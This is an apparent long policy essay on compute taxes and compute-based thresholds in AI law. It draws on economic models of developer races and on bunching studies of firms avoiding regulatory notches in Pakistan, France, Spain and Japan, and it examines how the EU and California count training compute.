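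In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) applies the Diamond–Mirrlees result to compute. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises the cost of all of them. It is also capital, and he argues that a tax on capital that can easily move elsewhere ends up lowering workers' wages. He is right about a tax meant only to raise revenue, but the result doesn't rule out charging for harm to third parties. Coal is also an input, for example, but it still makes sense to charge factories for the pollution they cause by burning it.

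Protecting jobs may be another reason to change the choice. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Stiglitz in which redistribution is costly, so a government may do better to discourage technology that replaces workers than to compensate them afterwards. Korinek and Lockwood think this could apply to compute taxes, but only while human labour still has substantial value. According to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics undermine the usual case against taxing capital, which is that workers need machines to become more productive. Albrecht replies that the usual case holds until robots have completely taken over.

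Korinek and Lockwood point out that existing taxes may in effect subsidise investment financed by debt, because companies can often deduct the cost of equipment faster than it wears out and can deduct interest as well. With a 10% subsidy, the developer in the example would buy 494 of compute and waste 4.9. A 10% charge would bring it back to 400. Albrecht would probably prefer to remove the subsidy, since he endorses Erik Brynjolfsson's suggestion to fix the tax code's bias towards machines before adding a new tax on them.

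Albrecht's most interesting objection is that the right corrective charge might be negative, meaning a subsidy. Companies learn from one another's training runs, and cheaper computing makes possible inventions that the producers of computing are never paid for. If each dollar of compute brought other people 10 cents of benefit, total value would be 440 with no policy, 444 with a 10% subsidy and 430 with a 10% tax. If each dollar instead did them 10 cents of harm, any charge up to about 22% would be better than none. Knowing whether compute does net harm is therefore more important than knowing exactly how much. Albrecht is sceptical of arguments from such spillovers, because people can assert them in either direction.

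Choi and Connell, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026), propose adjusting the rate to the evidence by taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. They argue that any fixed policy produces large losses if it is based on the wrong guess about whether AI replaces workers or complements them. No single developer has much influence over average wages, so the rule should also avoid most of the ratchet problem. But it corrects only for harm that appears in wages, so it doesn't account for the risk of a catastrophe.

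The practical objections are harder to answer. Albrecht expects any legal definition of taxable compute to be either so narrow that companies avoid it by relabelling, or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. The AI laws exclude phones and video games by counting only the training of very large models. This answers the objection better for a reporting threshold than for a tax, because a tax charges for every operation and so gives companies a reason to dispute the count, whatever its size.

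He also doubts that the tax would raise much money. But a corrective charge is meant to reduce harm, so low revenue is no objection to it. Bayesian Investor's *Compute Tax* (2026), a reply to Albrecht, defends the tax as a source of revenue, but only in an emergency, when better taxes already raise nearly all they can and a debt spiral threatens. It concedes that the tax would have significant deadweight costs.

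Companies can also train their models elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract data centres. Moving a data centre at least helps the people who lived near it if the harm is pressure on the local water or electricity supply, but it does nothing to prevent a global catastrophe. A government could instead charge for the compute used to train every model sold in its territory, wherever the training took place, but this would work only in markets that developers can't afford to leave.

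ITIF puts more weight on growth, arguing that taxing AI would slow the recovery in American labour productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects productivity to grow by 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates often above 3% in the 1960s. But customers pay for tools that make them more productive, so the developer's revenue already reflects part of this benefit, and only the part that nobody pays for weakens the case for a corrective charge.

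The think tank's remaining arguments are about tax revenue and jobs. It calculates that labour's share of income, about 57%, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and it estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. Supporters of the tax can reply that past experience is a poor guide if AI can do far more kinds of work than earlier machines. Even if ITIF is right about both, full employment would not reduce the damage a dangerous model could do.

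### When harm depends on use

A corrective charge should be based on compute only if harm rises with the amount of compute used. But two training runs of the same size might produce one model that forecasts the weather and another that helps people break into computer systems.

Suppose two developers each buy $400 of compute, and one causes 20 cents of harm per dollar spent while the other causes none. Total value is $720. A 10% charge on both, equal to the average harm, raises it to $727, but a 20% charge on the harmful developer alone would raise it to $733. The uniform charge achieves only a little over half of the possible gain because it also makes the harmless developer cut back.

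A compute charge also gives neither developer a reason to be more careful. In the original example, the developer might be able to cut the harm from 10 cents to 2 cents per dollar by spending one cent on precautions. Under a compute charge, it would owe 10 cents with or without the precautions, so it wouldn't take them. If it had to pay for the harm instead, the precautions would reduce its extra cost from 10 cents to 3, and total value would reach 388 instead of 364. Most of the possible improvement comes from using compute differently, and a charge on the quantity of compute achieves none of that part.

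Where governments can measure something closer to the harm than compute, they should charge for that instead. Even for the environmental damage from data centres, a charge on electricity or water would work better than one on compute, since some chips need less power than others for the same calculation. The same reasoning supports Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute only as a first filter for dangerous capabilities.

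### Races between developers

The harm from a dollar of compute also depends on how much the developer spends on safety, which may depend on its rivals. Several researchers have modelled this as a race, but their results follow from assumed equations, not from observations of AI companies.

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner receives a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer bears a cost. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

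performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The important term is θ, which measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable: if performance rises by 1%, safety falls by about θ%.

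With identical developers, a higher price of compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. The higher price makes developers buy less compute for both safety and performance. Less safety compute makes their models more dangerous, but less performance compute makes the models weaker and therefore easier to make safe. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster halves both kinds of compute. Its chance rises to 85% if θ is 2 but falls to 77% if θ is 0.5.

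Jensen and colleagues checked this result by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, but did not prove it. Their model also assumes that developers can't enter or leave the race. They offer little evidence about θ. They describe a possible case in which cheaper compute would improve safety, citing a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size, but today's models are far more capable than those were.

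Who bears the cost also matters in this model. A very large subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because that developer can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger, because when θ is high, helping a weaker developer catch up encourages both to spend less on safety. Exempting smaller companies from a costly duty could have the same effect, although the duties in current laws probably cost too little for this to matter much.

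*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the effect of resources depends on the number of firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more rivals, each firm puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms do this because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

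In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because they put part of the extra into safety, but above the critical number of firms the effect on risk reverses. A compute tax in a market with few firms might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. An audited report might help a firm credibly commit to moving more slowly, which should lead its rivals to slow down too.

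A government could also make developers pay for the disaster itself. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models a race that stops only if developers bear the cost of a disaster, and derives how much liability this would require. Liability gives developers a reason to take care as well as to hold back, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would leave nobody alive to collect.

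### Safety standards that backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a minimum safety standard instead of a price. One company creates a general-purpose model, another adapts it for a particular use, and they share the revenue. Either can pay to make the product safer, and a safer product earns more. In their example without regulation, the first company brings safety to 0.25 on an arbitrary scale and the second raises it to 0.50.

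Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The rule can still make the product less safe, because the creator knows that the specialist must now make up any shortfall. If they split the revenue equally, the creator does best by spending nothing on safety, and the specialist does just enough to comply, so safety falls to 0.49. With the same equations, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the creator would lose more in revenue than it saved by not spending on safety.

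Standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, the finished product is twice as safe as without regulation, and each company's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have gained if both had invested more, but neither could trust the other to do so. The American state laws avoid the arrangement that backfires, because they regulate the developer of the general-purpose model and mostly require disclosure, not a minimum level of safety.

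The backfiring result also depends on how the market works. Tsoy adds competition between specialist companies, models their bargaining with the creator in more detail, and finds that minimum standards raise safety investment on either side. Strict standards still reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the creator out of the market. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, so it offers little guidance on how developers would respond to standards for catastrophic risks.

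## How firms respond to thresholds

In the examples so far, the same duties applied to every developer. The AI laws instead exempt developers below a threshold and place a whole set of duties on those above it. A company planning a model just above the threshold can escape those duties by making the model slightly smaller, while a company planning one far above it can escape them only by building something much smaller.

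Economists call such a threshold a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) uses the term for tax rules under which a small change in behaviour causes a jump in the tax owed. Most income taxes have kinks instead, where a higher rate applies only to income above a threshold, so someone who earns slightly more owes only slightly more. The AI laws create notches because the first operation beyond 10^26 triggers all the duties of a covered developer.

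### What a developer gives up by staying below

In the earlier examples, a developer that spent C million dollars on compute gained V = b√C − C, where b, which was 40 or 8, measures how much the developer gets out of compute. The gain is largest when the developer spends C* = b²/4, and it then also equals C*.

Suppose a law places a duty costing D on any developer that spends more than T. The duty is flat, so a developer that crosses the threshold still spends C* and is left with C* − D. A developer that would have preferred to cross can instead spend exactly T, which yields b√T − T. Since b is 2√C*, staying at the threshold costs it

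C* − 2√(C*T) + T = (√C* − √T)²

The developer stays if this loss is smaller than D. With a threshold of $300 million, the choices are as follows.

| Preferred spending ($ million) | Loss from staying at 300 | With a duty of 1 | With a duty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.3 | Stays | Stays |
| 350 | 1.9 | Crosses | Stays |
| 400 | 7.2 | Crosses | Stays |
| 450 | 15.2 | Crosses | Crosses |
| 600 | 51.5 | Crosses | Crosses |
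| 3,000 | 1,403 | Crosses | Crosses |

Developers stay at the threshold if the loss from doing so is no more than D, which holds for preferred spending up to T + 2√(TD) + D. A $10 million duty holds back developers that would have spent up to about $420 million, and a $1 million duty holds back those that would have spent up to about $336 million. Cutting the duty by 90% shrinks the affected range by only about 70% because, as with the excess burden, the last dollars of compute barely pay for themselves, so even a light duty is enough to make a developer give them up. A developer that prefers to spend $3 billion would lose about $1.4 billion by staying at the threshold, which is more than any plausible reporting duty would cost.

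The same formula applies to the hypothetical company that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 41 trillion tokens. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, it would have cut its spending from $84 million to about $69 million and lost about $0.8 million in value. A large developer's duties could plausibly cost more than this loss in staff time alone, so stopping early could be reasonable.

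These figures assume the same elasticity of 2 as before. If it is 1, closer to Hall's estimate for research spending, a $10 million duty holds back only developers whose preferred spending is at most about $381 million. The formula also assumes that a slightly smaller model is only slightly less valuable. If customers mostly buy the best model available, a developer that falls just behind its rivals could lose far more than the formula implies.

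Staying below the threshold isn't always wasteful. A developer that prefers 400 gives up $7.2 million but saves $10 million in compliance work, so it comes out $2.8 million ahead. Nobody else loses money, but the public loses whatever the report would have revealed. If the duty were a $10 million tax instead, the developer would still gain $2.8 million, but the state would lose $10 million, for a net loss of $7.2 million. Avoiding a report therefore does more harm the more useful the report would have been, and little harm if nobody would have learned from it.

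### Inferring the cost from the pattern

If hundreds of developers faced this threshold, an outsider could detect the response without knowing anyone's plans. Developers that would have spent between $300 million and $420 million would all spend just under $300 million instead, leaving a gap above the threshold. Economists call this crowding bunching, and can use it to estimate the cost of a duty.

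Kleven and Waseem developed a way of doing this with Pakistani tax returns in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), published in its final version as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013). They count the taxpayers in narrow income bands and fit a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the bands near the notch, where the tax has distorted them. Across the omitted bands, the curve estimates how many taxpayers would have been there without the notch. Comparing this estimate with the real counts gives the excess below the notch and the shortfall above it.

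Suppose that without the threshold there would have been two developers for every $1 million of spending in this range. An excess of 240 developers at $300 million must then have come from a range $120 million wide, so the developer who moved furthest would otherwise have spent $420 million. That developer was almost indifferent between staying at the threshold and crossing it, so the duty costs about as much as it gave up by staying. The formula gives (√420 − √300)², or about $10 million.

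The calculation underestimates the cost if some developers don't respond even though they would benefit. They may not know about the rule, or may find changing their plans too much trouble. If half of them don't respond, the excess is only 120. An economist who ignored this would infer a range of $60 million and a cost of $2.7 million, little more than a quarter of the true cost.

Researchers can use income tax notches to measure how many people don't respond to a threshold. In Pakistan, the tax rate on a self-employed person's whole income rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so earning one more rupee cost about 7,500 rupees in tax. People just above the line worked more and took home less than they would have at the line. Nobody who understood the tax and could freely adjust their income would choose to be there, so those who remain can be counted as not responding.

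Kleven and Waseem examined about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008 and found that 50 to 80% of the self-employed in these ranges, and about 90% of wage earners, had not moved. They concluded that if nothing had kept people from moving, bunching would have been two to five times larger among the self-employed and ten times larger among wage earners. People who had filed before were less likely to be caught on the wrong side of a notch, which suggests that many of the others didn't understand it.

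The bunching was large and sharp, although the underlying elasticities were small, about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners. People who respond little to ordinary changes in tax rates will still adjust their income to avoid a notch. A 2008 reform confirmed the notches' effect. It let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks, which in effect removed the old notches. Bunching at those notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced no statistically significant bunching.

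Bunching can also have causes unrelated to the law. Almost 60% of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands of rupees, and the government had also put the notches at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem allowed for this by measuring how many people bunched at similar round numbers without a notch. The AI thresholds are round numbers too, so a developer might aim for 10^26 operations, or describe its run as that size, without thinking of the law.

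A more serious limitation is that bunching shows that the reported figure has moved, but not whether people worked less or merely declared less. Kleven and Waseem could compare wage earners' taxable income with the wages their employers reported, which suggested that about two-thirds of the response was a change in what people actually earned. Most studies of firms have no such independent record.

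### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence that firms stay small to avoid regulation comes from France. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the labour ministry detailed monthly reports on their contracts. It also faces higher costs if it makes ten or more people redundant at once. Tax records show far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49.

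*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses the drop in the number of French firms at 50 workers to estimate the cost of the duties that begin at that size. Its data cover about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007, and its main estimates come from manufacturing firms in 2000. The method relies on firm sizes following a power law in most countries, which means that the number of firms plotted against size forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. In France the line breaks at 50 workers and continues at a lower level. A one-off cost at the threshold would produce only a peak just below it and a gap just above it. A cost that rises with the number of workers would also shrink every firm above the threshold and lower the whole line beyond that point. The size of the drop implies that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour.

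A firm hiring its fiftieth worker takes on duties that cost an estimated fifth of one worker's annual pay. By 100 workers, the estimated cost has grown to about 1.4 workers' annual pay, so most of the burden falls on firms well above the threshold. The cost of AI reporting duties probably doesn't grow with training compute in the same way, so there is less reason to expect developers far above 10^26 operations to limit the compute they use.

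Garicano and colleagues also found that firms tend to stay just below the threshold. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 in the following year, compared with 4% of those at 47 and 2% of those at 52. In their model, the cost to the economy is 3.4% of GDP, partly because French wages can't fall enough to offset the duties, and unemployment rises by about 140,000. With fully flexible wages, the cost would be 1.3% of GDP. Almost all of that 1.3% is the cost of compliance, and only 0.02% of GDP is output lost because firms are the wrong size.

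The 2.3% tax estimate depends on how quickly a firm's returns are assumed to diminish as it grows. This rate can't be determined from the data on firm sizes, so Garicano and colleagues took a value from earlier research. With other values that economists have used, the same distribution of firm sizes implies a tax of between 0.7% and 5.9%.

Some firms that report 49 employees may actually have more. Garicano and colleagues argued that most report honestly, because employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy penalties, France had over 2,000 inspectors, and workers are hard to hide. They also found that investment per worker rises just below the threshold, as expected if firms are buying machines instead of hiring. But a firm with 52 workers that declares 49 would also appear to invest more per worker, because its investment would be divided among too few people.

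*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) tests this by comparing the headcount on each French firm's tax return with one rebuilt from social security records, in which employers must declare each worker individually. The peak at 49 employees disappears in the rebuilt figures.

Declared and rebuilt headcounts often differ for innocent reasons, even far from the threshold. But as the rebuilt headcount approaches 50, the share of firms that declare too few workers rises from about 50% to 70%. The share that leave out exactly one worker jumps at 50 employees, the share that leave out exactly two jumps at 51, and the pattern continues to more than 20 workers above the threshold. Each of these omissions brings the declared number to 49. If errors in the social security data explained this pattern, firms with 48 workers should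 also be more likely to overstate their headcount by exactly one, but they aren't.

Firms risked little by misstating their headcount, which tax officials generally didn't check because it didn't affect the tax bill. The headcount also shouldn't have determined whether a firm needed a works council, since the labour code uses a different measure that adjusts for part-time work. Yet among firms with a single site, the share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, with no such jump when the reconstructed legal measure reached 50. Workers and outsiders couldn't easily calculate the legal measure, so understating the headcount seems to have let firms ignore their duties in practice. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had no works council election on record.

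This undermines much of the original estimate, which assumes that firms above the threshold comply and that those below it are really smaller. Garicano and colleagues checked their results with social security data and thought they could still see a drop at 50, though a less clear one. But Askenazy and colleagues found no drop, and their result is more convincing because their reconstruction follows the same definition as the tax return. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a policy brief on the French findings, recommends more direct monitoring of compliance and caution about cost estimates that assume it. Some French firms probably did stay small, but the peak at 49 comes mostly from firms changing what they report.

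### Spanish firms and closer monitoring

A special unit of the Spanish tax authority, with more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority, monitors firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Crossing that threshold doesn't change a firm's tax rates or the forms it must file. The only change is that the firm can expect closer scrutiny, so the threshold is a good test of how much firms will do to avoid it.

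Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied accounts from 1995 to 2007, covering more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. They found clear bunching just below the €6 million threshold. Firms near it reduced their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. Many didn't respond, and the average reduction among those that did was between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6 to 8.7%.

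Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez examined these firms' spending on materials and wages to work out whether they were selling less or hiding sales. If productive firms were really selling less to stay below the threshold, they should need less of both per euro of revenue than the firms around them, so both ratios should jump at the threshold. The wage ratio did, but the materials ratio fell sharply. This fits tax evasion better, since a firm can overstate its purchases of materials to reduce its profit tax and value-added tax, and pay some wages off the books to avoid payroll tax. The comparison can't prove how any single firm behaved, but it rules out the possibility that firms stayed below the threshold only by selling less.

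Firms also bunched more in sectors such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale, where most customers are other businesses and sales leave a paper trail. That trail does little to make sales harder to hide until someone examines it. A manufacturer that crosses the threshold has to expect auditors to compare its records with its customers', whereas a restaurant paid in cash has less to fear from an audit.

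The cost of crossing a reporting threshold can depend on what auditors would find. A careful AI developer might lose only the $10 million it spends on compliance, while a careless one might also expect embarrassing findings that would cost it another $40 million in lost contracts and delays. If the threshold were $300 million, a careful developer would stay below it even if it would otherwise have spent up to $420 million, and a careless one even if it would have spent up to about $595 million. The companies with the most to hide would therefore be the most likely to avoid reporting. This holds only if the report would reveal the problem. A developer that can describe its practices vaguely has less reason to avoid reporting.

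### American disclosure rules and Japanese cars

Bunching methods were first used to study taxes, but Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) notes that researchers are starting to apply them elsewhere. Two applications are particularly relevant to the AI laws, because one concerns disclosure duties and the other concerns a threshold that engineers can design around.

Many American disclosure and governance rules for listed companies have thresholds based on public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies bunch below several of these thresholds, and used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost.

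A company can keep its float low without shrinking its business or lying. It might issue fewer shares or leave more of them with its founders. Either step really changes ownership but needn't reduce what the company produces, though it can slow growth if the company needed the money from new shares. Bunching in the float looks the same in all these cases, so a cost estimate based on it includes whatever the companies gave up but can't show how much of that was output.

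Ito and Sallee (2018) studied Japanese fuel-economy rules, which set easier targets for heavier cars. Economists call this attribute-based regulation because the standard a product must meet depends on a second characteristic that the regulator isn't trying to change. The targets fell in steps as weight increased, so adding a few kilograms could move a car into a category with an easier target.

Suppose that cars lighter than 1,000 kilograms must travel 20 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and other cars only 18. A manufacturer whose car weighs 990 kilograms and travels 18.5 kilometres on a litre could improve the engine, or it could add 10 kilograms and comply at once. Adding weight is probably much cheaper, so a rule meant to reduce fuel use can lead the manufacturer to increase it slightly. The extra weight also makes the car more dangerous to other people in a collision.

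Ito and Sallee found that cars bunched at the weights where the targets became easier. Unlike in the usual pattern, the cars had moved up to the threshold from below. Hsu (2020), in *Bunching*, a set of lecture slides on the method, explains that researchers must know which side the extra cars came from to estimate what the distribution would have been without the threshold. Ito and Sallee assumed that the extra cars at each step came evenly from the range between that step and the one below. The response was real, because the manufacturers built heavier cars. Weight is much easier to verify than a firm's revenue or average number of employees, which probably left manufacturers less room to respond by changing only what they reported.

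The American state AI laws impose some duties only on developers above a revenue threshold. If two developers train identical models using more than 10^26 operations, only the one with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. A company near that threshold could avoid the extra duties by reducing its revenue for the year, without making its models safer. Suppose the duties cost $10 million and the company keeps 40 cents of profit from each additional dollar of sales. If it expected revenue of $510 million, it could turn away $10 million of business and lose $4 million in profit, which is less than the duties would cost. Turning away business would remain worthwhile for any expected revenue below $525 million. Delaying some sales until January, as far as accounting rules allow, would cost even less because the company would keep almost all of the profit.

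Compute is also a characteristic of this kind, since legislators use it only as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. If a developer cuts its compute and its model becomes less capable, the public may be a little safer. But if a more efficient method lets the developer build an equally capable model with less compute, the duties no longer apply and the risk is the same. The developer then resembles the car manufacturer, except that its new method is useful in itself.

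### From thousands of firms to a few developers

The French and Spanish studies had enough firms to draw a smooth curve through the distribution. Few companies train models anywhere near 10^26 operations, so researchers can't apply the same method to them. Suppose each of ten developers had a one-in-five chance of choosing a run just above the threshold, in the range where bunching would leave a gap. Even if none of them responded to the law, the range would still be empty about one time in nine, so an empty range would prove very little. Evidence about AI developers has to come from more direct sources, such as their plans and designs, or what they say about particular decisions.

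Compute thresholds also have no equivalent of the Pakistani income range that nobody would sensibly choose. An extra rupee of income is worth one rupee to everyone, but the value of extra compute differs between developers, and outsiders cannot observe it. A company just above the threshold might have misunderstood the law or found that a slightly larger model was worth far more to it.

Spending on compute is also lumpy, because developers build or rent large clusters and can't always choose an exact budget. Suppose the developer that prefers to spend $400 million can choose only between that and a $200 million cluster. Choosing the smaller cluster would lose it about $34 million, so it would accept a duty that costs $10 million and cross the threshold. Lumpy choices like this should reduce bunching below the threshold. But once a developer has a cluster, it can usually stop a training run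 at almost any point and use the remaining time for other work, so the last part of a run is much easier to adjust than a French firm's workforce.

Growth probably makes the biggest difference. In an average year, only about 550 of the firms in the French sample grew past 49 employees, so a firm near the threshold could expect to stay there for a long time. If a developer's preferred run grew fourfold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs, it would go from 300 to 420 in about three months. If the duty cost $1 million, the developer would spend only about one month in the range where staying below the threshold is worthwhile. It would have a reason to cut back a run only if it started a large one in that period.

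A developer that starts a run next year can postpone the duties by staying below the threshold this year, but it can't expect to escape them. If it prefers to spend $400 million this year, it will prefer to spend $1.6 billion next year, when staying at $300 million would cost it more than $500 million. Some compliance costs, such as writing the first safety framework, come only once, and avoiding the threshold for a year only delays them. If the whole $10 million were a one-off cost, a year's delay would save about $0.7 million in interest at 8%. The developer would then hold back only if its preferred spending were between $300 million and about $331 million, instead of up to $420 million.

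Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that growth and past decisions also cause problems for the standard method. The method treats each year's distribution separately, although a firm's size this year depends on its size last year, and the threshold may cause some firms to leave the data. In an application to charities, Marx found that the standard method overestimated bunching. The method would be poorly suited to a fast-growing industry with frequent entry, even if there were more developers.

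Some developers grow more slowly than the leaders. A company with a steady budget could train one model a year just below the threshold, though falling chip prices would bring it closer to the threshold each year. The European and American evidence is a better guide to how such a company would behave. The company may even respond more than most of the firms in those studies did. Many Pakistani taxpayers failed to respond because they didn't understand the tax schedule, but a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model plans its compute in advance and can afford legal advice.

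Rapid growth gives less protection against changes in reporting, because changing a count costs so little. If one defensible method gives a figure 20% lower than another, a developer could use it to report any run up to 25% above the threshold as below it. In the example, developers could do this for runs costing up to $375 million, while a $1 million duty would lead them to make real cuts only for runs up to $336 million. When duties are light, then, more developers could recount their compute than would gain from using less of it.

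French employers understated a number that officials rarely checked, and many of them escaped duties that were supposed to depend on a different number. Compute reporting could have a similar problem, because AI developers calculate their own training compute and those that claim to be below the threshold file nothing for a regulator to question. Cloud providers' records could provide an independent check, as social security data did in France, but only for developers that rent their chips. The French records were available for years before anyone used them to check the peak at 49 in detail.

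## What is counted, where the line is drawn and when it moves

A developer can lower its reported compute by recounting only as far as the law's definition of what counts allows. The definition mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because most training compute then went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in an article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of all training compute at the time. Developers have since moved more compute into later stages and into work that supports training without being part of it.

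A rule that counts only some of this compute gives developers an incentive to favour the rest. A developer close to the threshold can get below it by moving operations from a counted activity to an uncounted one.

### Which operations count

The AI Act counts the computation used before release to improve a model's capabilities, and its recitals give pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines build on this definition. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) or other material modification.

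| Use of compute | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes | The statute doesn't mention it |
| Training a model whose outputs then train a smaller one | Unclear for the smaller model's total | The statute doesn't mention it |
| Modifying another company's model | Above a third of the original model's compute | Apparently only if the modifier's own compute passes 10^26 |
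| Running the finished model for users | No | No |

Both laws include post-training, but they give every operation the same weight, and Epoch AI objects that some operations add far more capability than others. It compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. o1-high was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, and it could also run for longer before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48% to 77%, and on the hardest problems in a mathematics test it rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch's best guess is that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

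Suppose one developer spends 1.1 × 10^26 operations on pre-training alone, and another spends 8 × 10^25 on pre-training and 8 × 10^24 on reasoning training. The second model is probably more capable, but only the first exceeds the 10^26 threshold. The law probably has little to do with developers choosing the second approach, since reasoning training already added more capability per operation. Even so, the threshold can miss models it is meant to catch. These proportions may have become outdated quickly, because Epoch reported that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace it would soon have caught up with pre-training compute, perhaps with smaller gains per operation.

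The two laws differ more on synthetic data, training material that another model has written. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that Epoch considers an extreme case, generating this material took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. A developer with the same proportions might use 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2.25 × 10^25 for generating data. Under a European-style count the total is 1.125 × 10^26, but a developer that reads California's wording narrowly could report 9 × 10^25. Near the threshold, a narrow reading therefore gives developers an incentive to shift compute from training to generating data.

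Distillation opens a wider gap. A large "teacher" model produces outputs, and a smaller "student" learns to imitate them. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. Take a developer that spends 9 × 10^25 on training a teacher, 1.5 × 10^25 on producing its outputs and 2 × 10^25 on training the student. The student's total could be any of three figures:

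- 2 × 10^25, counting its own training;
- 3.5 × 10^25, adding the teacher's outputs;
- 1.25 × 10^26, adding the teacher's training as well.

Epoch finds that current policies typically use the narrowest of these. Neither the teacher nor the student then passes 10^26, although the project as a whole did. If the teacher alone were above the threshold, the developer would already have duties under California's law, but it might not have to publish a transparency report for the student. Companies have a commercial reason to distil their models, since small ones are cheaper and faster to run, so selling a distilled model is weak evidence that a developer was avoiding the law. Epoch also finds that the rules miss the large amount of compute used by reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

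Its last criticism is that neither law counts the compute a trained model uses when it works with external tools or takes more time to think, though both can improve its performance. Claude Code, an Anthropic product, gives the company's Claude model access to external tools and databases, which makes it much better at programming without further training.

A developer could therefore train a model less and make up the difference with more computation when the model runs, but the extra computation adds up if the model is popular. The hypothetical company that stopped at 41 trillion tokens saved about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose its slightly weaker model must write 20% more tokens to give equally good answers. Running a model with 400 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token. If customers would otherwise have used 10^14 tokens, the extra tokens take 1.6 × 10^25 operations,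 which is less than the company saved in training. At 10^15 tokens, they take more than seven times what it saved. Training less makes most sense for a model with few users, such as one a developer keeps for its own research.

### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies build on a model that another company trained. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk, a third is 10^25. A company that adds 9 × 10^24 operations takes on no new provider duties, but one that adds 1.1 × 10^25 becomes responsible for a model with systemic risk.

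If a modifier doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the modifier must instead use a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

| Compute in the original model | Limit on the modification in the EU | Apparent limit in California |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
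| Unknown, but above 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^26 |

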